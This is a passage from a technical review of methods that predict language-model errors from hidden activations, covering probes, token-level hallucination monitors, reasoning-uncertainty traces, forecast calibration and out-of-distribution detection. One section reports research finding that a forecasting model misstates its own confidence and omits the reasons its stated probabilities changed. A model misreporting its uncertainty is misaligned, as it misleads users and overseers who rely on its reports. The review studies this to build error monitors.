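The probe beat every alternative for all six models on cities and birth years. It led the best alternative by 0.07 to 0.22 AUROC on cities and by 0.06 to 0.12 on birth years. The difference ranged from −0.04 to 0.11 on Olympic medals and from −0.08 to 0.35 on sums. On sums, the probe did worse only for Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.913. These figures come from the paper's results table, which does not match the ranges in its text.

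The text classifiers did better than the activation probe on new trivia questions. Text-based logistic regression beat the probe for five of the six models, and boosted trees beat it for all six. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues call the probe's disadvantage slight, which is fair for logistic regression but less so for the trees, whose average lead was 0.09. A stronger probe might close the gap, since this one used a difference-of-means design, which Lee and colleagues found much weaker than logistic regression on activations.

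The boosted trees did best on trivia but poorly everywhere else, perhaps because they had learned which trivia topics a model is bad at. On sums, both text classifiers averaged below 0.5, so what they had learned from trivia made their predictions worse than chance. The probe still ranked the errors well, which suggests that its direction reflects something more general than trivia topics. But simpler classifiers often transfer better, as in the experiments by Srey and colleagues, so the probe's advantage may be partly due to the choice of classifier.

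No method worked on GSM8K, where the probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60. The models solved only 11 to 44% of these problems, which is low for their size and suggests that they answered without writing out their working. The activations still contain some information about these errors, because directions fitted to GSM8K classified 65 to 67% of its questions correctly, compared with 50% for directions fitted to trivia. The researchers suggest that factual and mathematical correctness may lie along different directions.

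Good ranking also did not guarantee accurate classification. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on the city questions, but with a threshold chosen on trivia it classified only 50% of the answers correctly. The scores had evidently shifted as a group while mostly keeping their order. A probe fitted to the city questions, with its own threshold, reached 77%. Applying a probe to a new kind of question therefore requires some labelled examples, if only to set the threshold. About 160 labelled trivia questions were enough to fit a reasonable direction, and 2,560 did as well as 48,540.

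Some of the models occasionally wrote "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer. The questions that got this response had lower probe scores than those the models answered incorrectly. The direction may therefore track something like confidence, which the model's behaviour reflects only when it is very low.

### Will the program pass its tests?

Programming tasks are convenient for this research because unit tests can check answers automatically. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model's first attempt passed the unit tests on 40.1% of the tasks. A logistic-regression probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random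 splits of the tasks.

The number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657 by itself. To check whether the probe was just reading length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the 2,560 entries of the activation:

$$h_j = a_j + b_j L + r_j$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, $a_j + b_j L$ is the line's prediction for entry $j$ at that length, and $r_j$ is the remainder. The probe received only these remainders. For example, if an entry is typically 2 for a 200-token prompt and 4 for a 400-token prompt, a 400-token prompt with a value of 4.5 gives a remainder of 0.5. With length removed this way, the AUROC fell only to 0.842.

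A straight line would miss a curved relationship, so some information about length could remain. But Di Cicco also gave length alone to three non-linear models, and none scored above 0.657, so length cannot explain a score of 0.842.

Task difficulty might explain the probe's score, since a probe that only recognised hard tasks would probably score well. LiveCodeBench grades its tasks as easy, medium or hard, but the study has no baseline that uses these grades. The model was also limited to 1,024 tokens per attempt, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need long programs.

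### After 48 tokens of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a monitor can wait for some of that reasoning and still warn before the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The main task is a set of logic puzzles in which the model must decide from some facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

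In 56% of 1,557 answers, the model had already stated the correct conclusion before the line that gives the final answer, so reading activations at that line would often be too late. The study therefore read activations only from the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens. This left 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same 48 tokens. A word-count classifier, which read the prompt and those tokens and gave more weight to rarer words, reached 0.641. But DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model trained to predict correctness from the same text, reached 0.770. Its difference from the probe was well within the margin of error.

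The DeBERTa result depends on which answer is judged. Ouro-RLTT often keeps writing after its first answer and may give another. Judging the first answer instead of the last lowered DeBERTa's score to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. On a second, larger set of puzzles, which used the first answer throughout, the two were close again, at 0.701 for DeBERTa and 0.683 for the probe. Together, the two sets give little reason to think the activations held useful information missing from the text.

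### Output confidence is better, but later

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared probes with output confidence on 500 TriviaQA questions, using seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for its length. They trained probes at five positions, from the last token of the prompt (position 0) to the fourth token of the answer.

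| Model | Correct answers | Probe at position 0 | Best probe, positions 0 to 4 | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.658 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
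| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, output confidence outperformed the probe at even the best of the five positions, by 0.023 to 0.101. (The abstract gives a maximum gap of 0.157, which does not match these results.) Choosing the best position after seeing the results overstates the probe's performance. At position 0, the gap in these models was 0.07 to 0.16.

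The probes may be weaker than they need to be. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached 0.758 on TriviaQA with a simpler probe on the same Qwen model, though they trained it on far more questions.

Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's real advantage is its timing, because their confidence score requires a written answer. They add that the signal in larger models is strongest at position 0, but the evidence for this is weak. They compared position 0 with position 4, and only two of the seven differences had p-values below 0.05, the lower of which was 0.012. A standard correction for seven tests would require a p-value below about 0.007, so neither difference is significant after correction, although the paper states that one is. For Pythia-1.4B, the best probe also scored higher (0.726) than the probe at position 0 (0.663).

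A monitor can also use output probabilities before any text appears, because the model computes them for the first token of its answer at position 0. This reduces the timing advantage of reading activations. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) told Llama-3-8B to answer in one word, so that the first token would carry more of the answer, and built a confidence score from the highest probabilities for that token. On ParaRel, a dataset of simple factual questions, this score reached an AUROC of 0.692 when the training and test questions covered the same subjects, compared with 0.888 for a neural-network probe. When the subjects differed, the confidence score reached 0.731 and the probe 0.703. The probe therefore had a clear advantage only when the subjects were the same.

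### Steering does not fix the errors

If activations differ in a consistent direction between correct and incorrect answers, shifting them towards the correct side might prevent some errors. Roy and colleagues tried this in all seven models. They calculated the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers, then added a multiple of it at position 0, in the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

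The researchers tested only a narrow kind of intervention. Steering at the final layer instead made no difference, but they did not steer several layers or positions together. They note that they cannot tell from these results whether the direction plays no causal role or the intervention was too crude. A rate of exactly zero is also a little suspicious, because it stayed at zero even when the models sampled their answers at random, and resampling alone should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers do not report how often steering changed the answers at all.

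The looped-model study did check that steering affected the output. The effect grew with steering strength and lasted about 32 tokens. None of the seven ways tested for choosing the direction consistently raised the share of correct answers, though the tests were small. One method trained a small added component to do the steering. It earned more reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size.

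This kind of steering probably won't help much on factual questions, because one direction that separates right from wrong answers across thousands of questions cannot contain a particular person's birth year. It could at most help where the model stores the fact but fails to produce it. More attempts may not help much either. Di Cicco gave the model its failed program and the error message, for up to four further attempts, and the model fixed only 20 of 266 failures.

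### Self-knowledge or a hard question?

In the P(IK) experiment, the difference between the two models was small, so the score may mostly have reflected how hard a question is for any model. Some of the birth-year results fit the same explanation, since the probe could be detecting how famous the person is. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest probe scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whose birth years nearly any model is likely to have learned. A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored highly, but the model got his birth year wrong by ten years.

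Researchers have used several comparisons to separate these explanations, and each leaves something open.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length alone | Long prompts go wrong more often | Topic, difficulty and fame |
| Classifier on the question's text | Topic, wording and format | Difficulty that a text classifier cannot recognise |
| Human ratings or known features of the problem | Difficulty in general | Difficulty that the ratings or features miss |
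| Another model's activations | Anything both models can read in the question, including fame | Self-knowledge about gaps that both models share |
| Two answers to the same question | Everything about the question | Clues in the text of the answers |
| Trained reader of the answer's text | Clues in the written text | Clues that a better reader would find |

A small text classifier can predict a language model's errors surprisingly well from the questions alone. Seo and colleagues used sentence-BERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, to predict the errors of Llama-3-8B. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, even though an encoder this small can hold few facts. The researchers give several reasons for this result. Llama-3-8B answered nearly everything correctly in some ParaRel subjects and almost nothing in others. Questions with two options are easy to get right by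 luck. Reference answers can also be incomplete. For example, if a dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers are counted as errors.

The researchers then split ParaRel so that the training and test questions covered different subjects. The text classifier's score fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and the score of the probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. The researchers attribute this lead to the model's self-knowledge, but it is a rough measure. It overstates self-knowledge if Llama's activations contain signs of difficulty or fame that sentence-BERT doesn't capture, and may understate it if the model's knowledge varies with the question's subject.

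Human ratings give a more direct measure of difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained probes to predict how hard people find problems from a mathematics competition. The best predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.88, so an error probe could draw on this information. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used the same activations to predict both human difficulty and the model's own success. Human difficulty was easier to predict, but the probes for success still did better than word counts and prompt length, with AUROCs above 0.7 in most settings.

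When GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned at greater length, its success became harder to predict from the prompt, probably because more of the outcome then depended on steps that had not yet happened. Readings at the end of the prompt may therefore be less useful for models that reason extensively.

In the looped-model study, known features of the puzzles accounted for much of the prediction. On the second set of 1,164 puzzles, a baseline that used token probabilities and six puzzle features, such as length and the number of reasoning steps needed, reached an AUROC of 0.681. The activations reached 0.683. Combining the activations with the baseline gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Adding the activation at the end of the prompt to the puzzle features raised the AUROC by only 0.026, and the interval for that gain also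 included zero. For this model and task, activations read before the reasoning starts add little to knowing how hard the puzzle is.

Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Among 73 such pairs, the probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the token probabilities and puzzle features and 75% for the word-count classifier. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher 76% of the time when the incorrect answer came sooner, but only 52% of the time in the remaining pairs. The probe may mainly detect that the model is about to answer early, since early answers to these puzzles are more often wrong. On GSM8K and with a related model, the results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

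Activations at the end of the prompt cannot be used to compare different answers to the same question, because all the answers share them. Once the model has written an answer, the text can be a strong alternative to activations for predicting errors. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer match or beat hidden-state probes when models write their own answers.

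To remove such clues, the same study gave the model puzzles in which an ant follows a series of moves on a grid, each with a proposed final position. The wrong positions were correct answers to other puzzles, so the proposed position alone gave no clue to whether it was correct. On short paths, a probe reached 0.70 and a score from the model's output reached 0.59. On long paths, which the model could not follow without writing out steps, they reached 0.58 and 0.54. Activations can therefore contain information that the output does not reflect, but here the probe had a clear advantage only when the model could partly work out the answer.

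The best test so far of a reading taken at the end of the prompt is to compare it with a reading of a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using either the target's own activations or those of another model that had processed the same question. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no advantage in mathematics, and only Gemma's gave a small advantage on factual questions. Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' errors, so its advantage may come from representing the questions better.

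This result could still obscure some self-knowledge, because two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma lacks a fact, they will usually also predict that Llama lacks it. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where general difficulty does little to predict errors. On these questions, the target's own activations did better for facts, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three main models, averaged over layers, but still had no advantage in mathematics.

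The factual advantage appeared from about layer 10 to 15 and grew in later layers, which fits the idea that it arises as the model retrieves a fact. But the signal was very weak on these questions. The reported percentages imply that the target's own probes had average AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their performance on the full test sets. Familiarity with the subject therefore seems to matter a lot. A later section describes features inside models that respond to familiar names.

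A warning based on difficulty can still be useful, because models get hard questions wrong more often. An open model's activations might even be used to flag errors by a commercial model whose internals are private, given enough labelled answers from the commercial model. Such a warning would be least reliable for questions that most models answer correctly but the monitored model gets wrong.

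## What more can be read while the answer is being written?

A reading at the end of the prompt gives one risk score for the whole answer. This suits a trivia question, but a biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of names, dates and figures, most of them correct. If each of 30 details had a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, about 79% of such answers would contain at least one error. A warning that the answer contains a mistake would usually be true, but it would not show where the mistake was.

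A token-level monitor computes a score from the activations at every token the model writes, so it can mark a single false date in a paragraph. It gives less advance notice than a signal read before generation begins. Depending on the method, the warning comes before, at or after the false token.

### Labelling names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained monitors of this kind for five open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started with prompts for long factual answers, such as biographies, accounts of court cases and research summaries with references. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, which gave the models many chances to make things up.

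Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, including people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. It searched for evidence about each one and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated, so an obscure but true detail can count as a hallucination if the search finds nothing.

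Many fact-checking systems rewrite an answer as a list of claims, which breaks the link to the original tokens. An entity has a fixed place in the text, so each of its tokens can take the entity's label. The researchers discarded any entity they could not match to the exact words of the answer.

The labels are decent but far from perfect. A human annotator agreed with them for 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of the errors but also flagged about 16% of the unaltered entities. These labelling mistakes limit how well any detector can score against the labels, and a probe may also learn some of them.

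### Training for one high score

The linear probe uses logistic regression to turn the hidden state $h_i$ at token $i$ into a probability $p_i$ that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. It reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The model has already chosen token $i$ when the probe reads $h_i$, so the probe can't flag a false token before it is generated. A system that shows text to the user after a slight delay could still withhold that token.

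An entity's label covers all of its tokens, but the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", perhaps only "02" is wrong, and the activations at "born" cannot reflect a digit the model has yet to choose. The researchers therefore combined two kinds of loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for tokens in a hallucinated entity and 0 for all others, and $y_s$ is the label of entity $s$. The loss $\ell(y, p)$ is $-\ln p$ if the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is 0. Most tokens lie outside any entity, so the weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside one and 1 for the rest.

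Suppose the three tokens of a false date get scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum gives a loss of $2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 4.02$, mostly because of the two low scores. The second sum uses only the highest score and gives 0.11. If the date were correct, the second sum would give 2.30, because one high score is enough for a false alarm. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token, but by the end one high score in each false entity is enough to keep the loss low. In testing, an entity's score is also the highest score among its tokens.

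A second version of the probe adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of trainable weights, to the model's layers before the probe. As with P(IK), training can then change the activations themselves, and so what the model writes. With the setting used for most of the LoRA results, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%, and its win rate against the original model was only 34%, as judged by GPT-4.1. A strong penalty on changes to the output probabilities prevented this damage and lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890, so there is little reason to omit it.

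### Long answers and short ones

The table gives AUROCs for the two Llama models. LongFact contains the long factual answers. HealthBench contains long answers to medical questions and was not used in training. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the token-level methods gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token.

| Test set | Model | Output entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
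|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
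| MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes had a clear advantage on long text. On short answers, output entropy beat the linear probe for the smaller model but not for the larger one. The TriviaQA scores are high partly because the researchers removed borderline cases, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

Output entropy and semantic entropy can both give a warning before the model writes a false token. The output entropy at each position is known before the model chooses the token there, but an entity's score is the highest value among all its tokens, so it isn't final until the model reaches the last one. For long answers, the semantic entropy score can be computed in full before the entity begins. The researchers took the text up to that point, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings varied.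 This takes a lot of computation, and a live system would need to know where the next entity starts. The method may also work poorly in long text because many true statements could come next. A biography could continue with a prize, a marriage or a book, and semantic entropy would be high even if the model knew about all of them.

The comparison probably overstates what hidden states add, because the probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, while the scores from output probabilities had no training. Results from Srey and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on output probabilities might close part of the gap.

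The probes still miss many hallucinated entities. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact and the linear probe 65%. For an answer with 40 supported and 10 hallucinated entities, the LoRA probe would give about seven correct warnings and four false ones. These figures cover only the labelled entities, so a live monitor might also raise false alarms elsewhere in the text.

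Probes trained on long answers seem to transfer better than probes trained on trivia. For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes on trivia. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however many examples they had. This fits the poor results that Srey and colleagues got when they applied short-answer probes to longer text. In contrast, the probes in the table did no worse on HealthBench, perhaps because their training answers covered many subjects, including medicine.

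Asking the model to check its own text worked less well. Obeso and colleagues showed the Llama models individual sentences from their answers and asked whether each contained a hallucination. AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long text. This check also can't run until the sentence is complete.

A more flexible probe might find more than a linear one. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report an AUROC of 0.953 for a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B's LongFact answers, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. These figures need checking, because the paper lists the same values for accuracy and AUROC to four decimal places. At the 10% false-alarm rate, the neural network's recall was only slightly higher than the linear probe's, at 0.702 compared with 0.689.

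Detectors that mark false passages also generalise less well than the HealthBench result might suggest. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) compared detectors on six tasks, including summarisation and translation. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector flags most of the false tokens and few others. A detector fine-tuned on the RAGTruth dataset scored 0.865 on questions about a supplied passage, a task from its training data, but 0.354 on biographies. GPT-5-mini, given only instructions, scored 0.603 and 0.525 on the same two tasks. All of these detectors read text rather than activations, so the result is only indirect evidence about probes. But the benchmark's unclear boundaries and noisy labels would affect probes too.

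### Judging text that another model wrote

A probe on the writing model's own activations could in principle detect uncertainty that does not show in the text. To test how much this matters, Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of their five models on that model's own answers, then tested it on answers written by the other four. The probe's AUROC on those answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the model's own answers.

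When one model reads another's answer, the reader's activations contain nothing about the writer's internal state beyond what the text reveals. So most of the probe's performance must come from the text and the reader's own knowledge. For example, a reader that has learned when a court decided a case might represent a wrong year differently from the right one. A name the reader has never encountered might also look suspicious, even if the writer had information about it.

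Larger readers did better, and text from smaller writers was easier to judge. The researchers suggest that a large model may write true statements that a small reader hasn't learned enough to verify. This fits the idea that the probe compares the text with what the reader has learned, but the larger readers also had more trainable LoRA parameters, which may have helped. As in the tests by Ashuach and colleagues, the reader and the writer may also be missing many of the same facts. Separating these explanations would require cases where only one of them has learned the fact.

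The main results in the table do not isolate the internal state of the model that wrote the answer either. Each probe trained on pooled answers from all five models, so more than half of its training text came from other models. The small loss between models does not rule out a signal of uncertainty found only in the writing model's activations, and a linear probe might depend on such a signal more than a LoRA probe does.

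The transfer between models also means that an open-weight model could monitor a commercial model's long answers, though it would have to process all the text. Labelled answers from one model can also be used to train a probe for another. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own.

### Checking intermediate answers

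Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer, then try another approach before giving a final one. A monitor can assess each intermediate answer and warn before the final one appears. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, did this for six open-weight models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Researchers split a model's reasoning wherever words such as "wait" and "alternatively" suggested that it was starting again. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each part and compare it with the correct one. They then trained a small neural network to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct, using the last layer's hidden state at the end of that part. In many cases, a linear probe was good enough. Because the prediction is made at the end of each part, any warning comes after the model has written the wrong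 intermediate answer.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes had AUROCs of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic questions. Most were well calibrated, but one had an expected calibration error of 0.14, despite the paper's claim that the error was always below 0.1. Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH worked well on the other. Those trained on logic questions ranked mathematical answers fairly well (AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81), but their calibration errors rose to 0.17 to 0.31. Probes trained on the mathematical datasets had AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.63 on logic questions.

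The researchers also read the hidden states before the model had written the next intermediate answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part, 69% halfway and 74% near the end, compared with a peak of 79%. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be nearly as accurate as the best probe. The AUROC also rose closer to the answer, which is better evidence of a real signal.

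However, the 491 test problems had about seven intermediate answers each, so most readings came after the model had already answered the same problem. If it was rechecking a correct answer, the next one would probably be correct too. An early reading may therefore partly reflect an answer already in the text, and the experiment does not show how well the probe predicts the first answer.

A probe that recognises correct answers can save computation by stopping the model once it reaches one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MATH by cutting off the reasoning at the first intermediate answer that scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no change in accuracy. With similar token use, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate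 answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

The savings do not include the cost of finding the intermediate answers, and the threshold would need resetting for a different kind of problem.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) later compared this kind of probe with output confidence in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They trained a probe for Qwen3-8B on MATH and tested it on 145 harder competition problems, with four attempts at each. The probe read the activations after all the reasoning, just before the final answer. Its AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a confidence score built from the token probabilities of the whole response. For a version of the model trained to state its confidence accurately, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. This is a substantial advantage over a standard method, although the model will often have stated the result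 in its reasoning already. The problems also came from competitions of different difficulty, which makes it easier for any detector to score well.

### How uncertainty changes during reasoning

A single confidence score for a long solution does not show how the model's confidence changed as it wrote. Suppose the average entropy in the first, middle and last thirds of one solution is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and in another it is 0.5 throughout. Both have an overall average of 0.5, but the model became more certain only in the first.

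Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, used this kind of pattern to predict whether a solution would end in the correct answer. They computed three quantities at each token, without training probes on activations: the entropy of the output probabilities, the value $p(1-p)$ for the chosen token's probability $p$, and how sensitive $p$ is to small changes in the model's parameters. The second is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9 and peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. The third estimates epistemic uncertainty and requires extra computation to get gradients.

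They described each series by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the solution, the slope of a straight line through it, and how well the line fits. They computed the same quantities for the eventual answer, which a live monitor would not have yet. A logistic regression on all 30 numbers reached AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.807 on GSM8K for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the AUROC was 0.799 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.519 and 0.550 for two of the smaller models.

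Entropy or $p(1-p)$ alone scored up to 0.78, slightly better than the gradient-based measure. Output probabilities therefore provide most of the benefit, without gradients or hidden states.

The warning can also come before the final answer. The best result on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens was 0.801. But solutions to grade-school problems can be quite short, particularly from models without training in long reasoning, so some may already contain the mistake or even the answer by that point.

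### Forecasts and stated probabilities

Questions about future events are a useful test of calibration because a forecaster has to give sensible probabilities even when nobody is certain of the answer. Sarfati and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model called EF-8B. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which developed the forecasting models. EF-8B receives a question, usually with a few news articles, reasons about it and gives an answer with a probability. It was right about 37% of the time, but its average stated confidence was about 50%.

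A probe that read the activations late in the reasoning ranked the forecasts no better than the model's stated probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe was still better calibrated on questions from two other news sources, though its calibration error rose to 0.140 on one of them.

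The researchers conclude that the model is overconfident more because it misreports its uncertainty than because it fails to recognize it. But the stated probabilities contained just as much information as the probe's about which forecasts were right, so adjusting them by a fixed rule, such as changing every 0.93 to 0.70, could have corrected the calibration without reading any activations. The forecasting experiment didn't test this, because it compared the trained probe only with unadjusted stated probabilities. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers did adjust the specially trained model's stated confidence, which was then slightly better calibrated than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143).

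Results from two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, are stronger evidence that activations can add information beyond the models' stated probabilities. Probes that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the final answer, had AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.783, compared with 0.669 and 0.691 for the stated probabilities. In some responses, the reasoning revealed the answer or the probability early. Without those responses, the probes' advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

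The activations may also reflect influences that the written reasoning leaves out. The researchers removed one news article at a time from EF-8B's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of them the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong because the model stated the changed probability and left out only the reason for it. They also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing overlapping words and characters, which could miss a small but important edit.

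For these forecasts, waiting for the reasoning gained little. Probes at the end of EF-8B's prompt already reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so the warning could come before the answer began. When the researchers made a larger model, EF-32B, skip its reasoning, it gave the same answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. They therefore let the model answer immediately when its first choice was clear, which cut token use by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. They identified these cases from the probabilities of possible answers, without a probe.

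## How can an unfamiliar input be recognised without examples of errors?

Most of the probes described so far learn from answers labelled right or wrong. Another approach needs only examples of ordinary inputs. Researchers record the model's activations on these inputs, describe the region they occupy, and measure how far the activation for a new input lies from it. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection or anomaly detection.

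The method doesn't require collecting errors in advance, so it might catch a kind of problem that has never come up before. But the distance measures only how unusual the input is, not whether unusual inputs get worse answers.

### Choosing what counts as normal

Defining "normal" is easy for a system with a narrow job but hard for a model trained on much of the internet, because nearly any English question resembles something in its training text.

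Studies avoid this problem in several ways. Some fine-tune a model on one task and treat the data for that task as normal. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a cooking recipe given to a model trained to summarise news articles. Other studies train a small model from scratch on text they control, so they know what it has not been trained on. Others choose a set of trusted inputs and look for inputs that differ from them.

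Only the small model trained from scratch cleanly tests whether an input is new to the model itself. The news summariser probably started from a model that had already processed many recipes, so a recipe is unfamiliar only relative to the later training. A detector built from trusted inputs measures distance from the examples the researcher included.

### Distance from a cloud of activations

The activations for normal inputs form a cloud of points. Ordinary distance from the centre is a poor guide to what is unusual, because the cloud is usually much wider in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

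$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the new activation, $\mu$ is the mean of the normal ones, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how pairs of entries vary together. If the entries vary independently, the formula divides each entry's squared deviation from the mean by that entry's variance, adds the results and takes the square root.

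Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with a mean of zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. The point $(3, 0)$ has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$ from the mean. The point $(0, 1.5)$ is half as far from the mean in straight-line distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{2.25/0.25} = 3$. The second entry varies less, so a value of 1.5 there is more unusual than a value of 3 in the first.

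Many papers leave out the square root, which gives 2.25 and 9 and keeps the same order. The squared version also has a probabilistic meaning. If the cloud follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with density $p$, then

$$-\log p(h) = \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(h)^2$$

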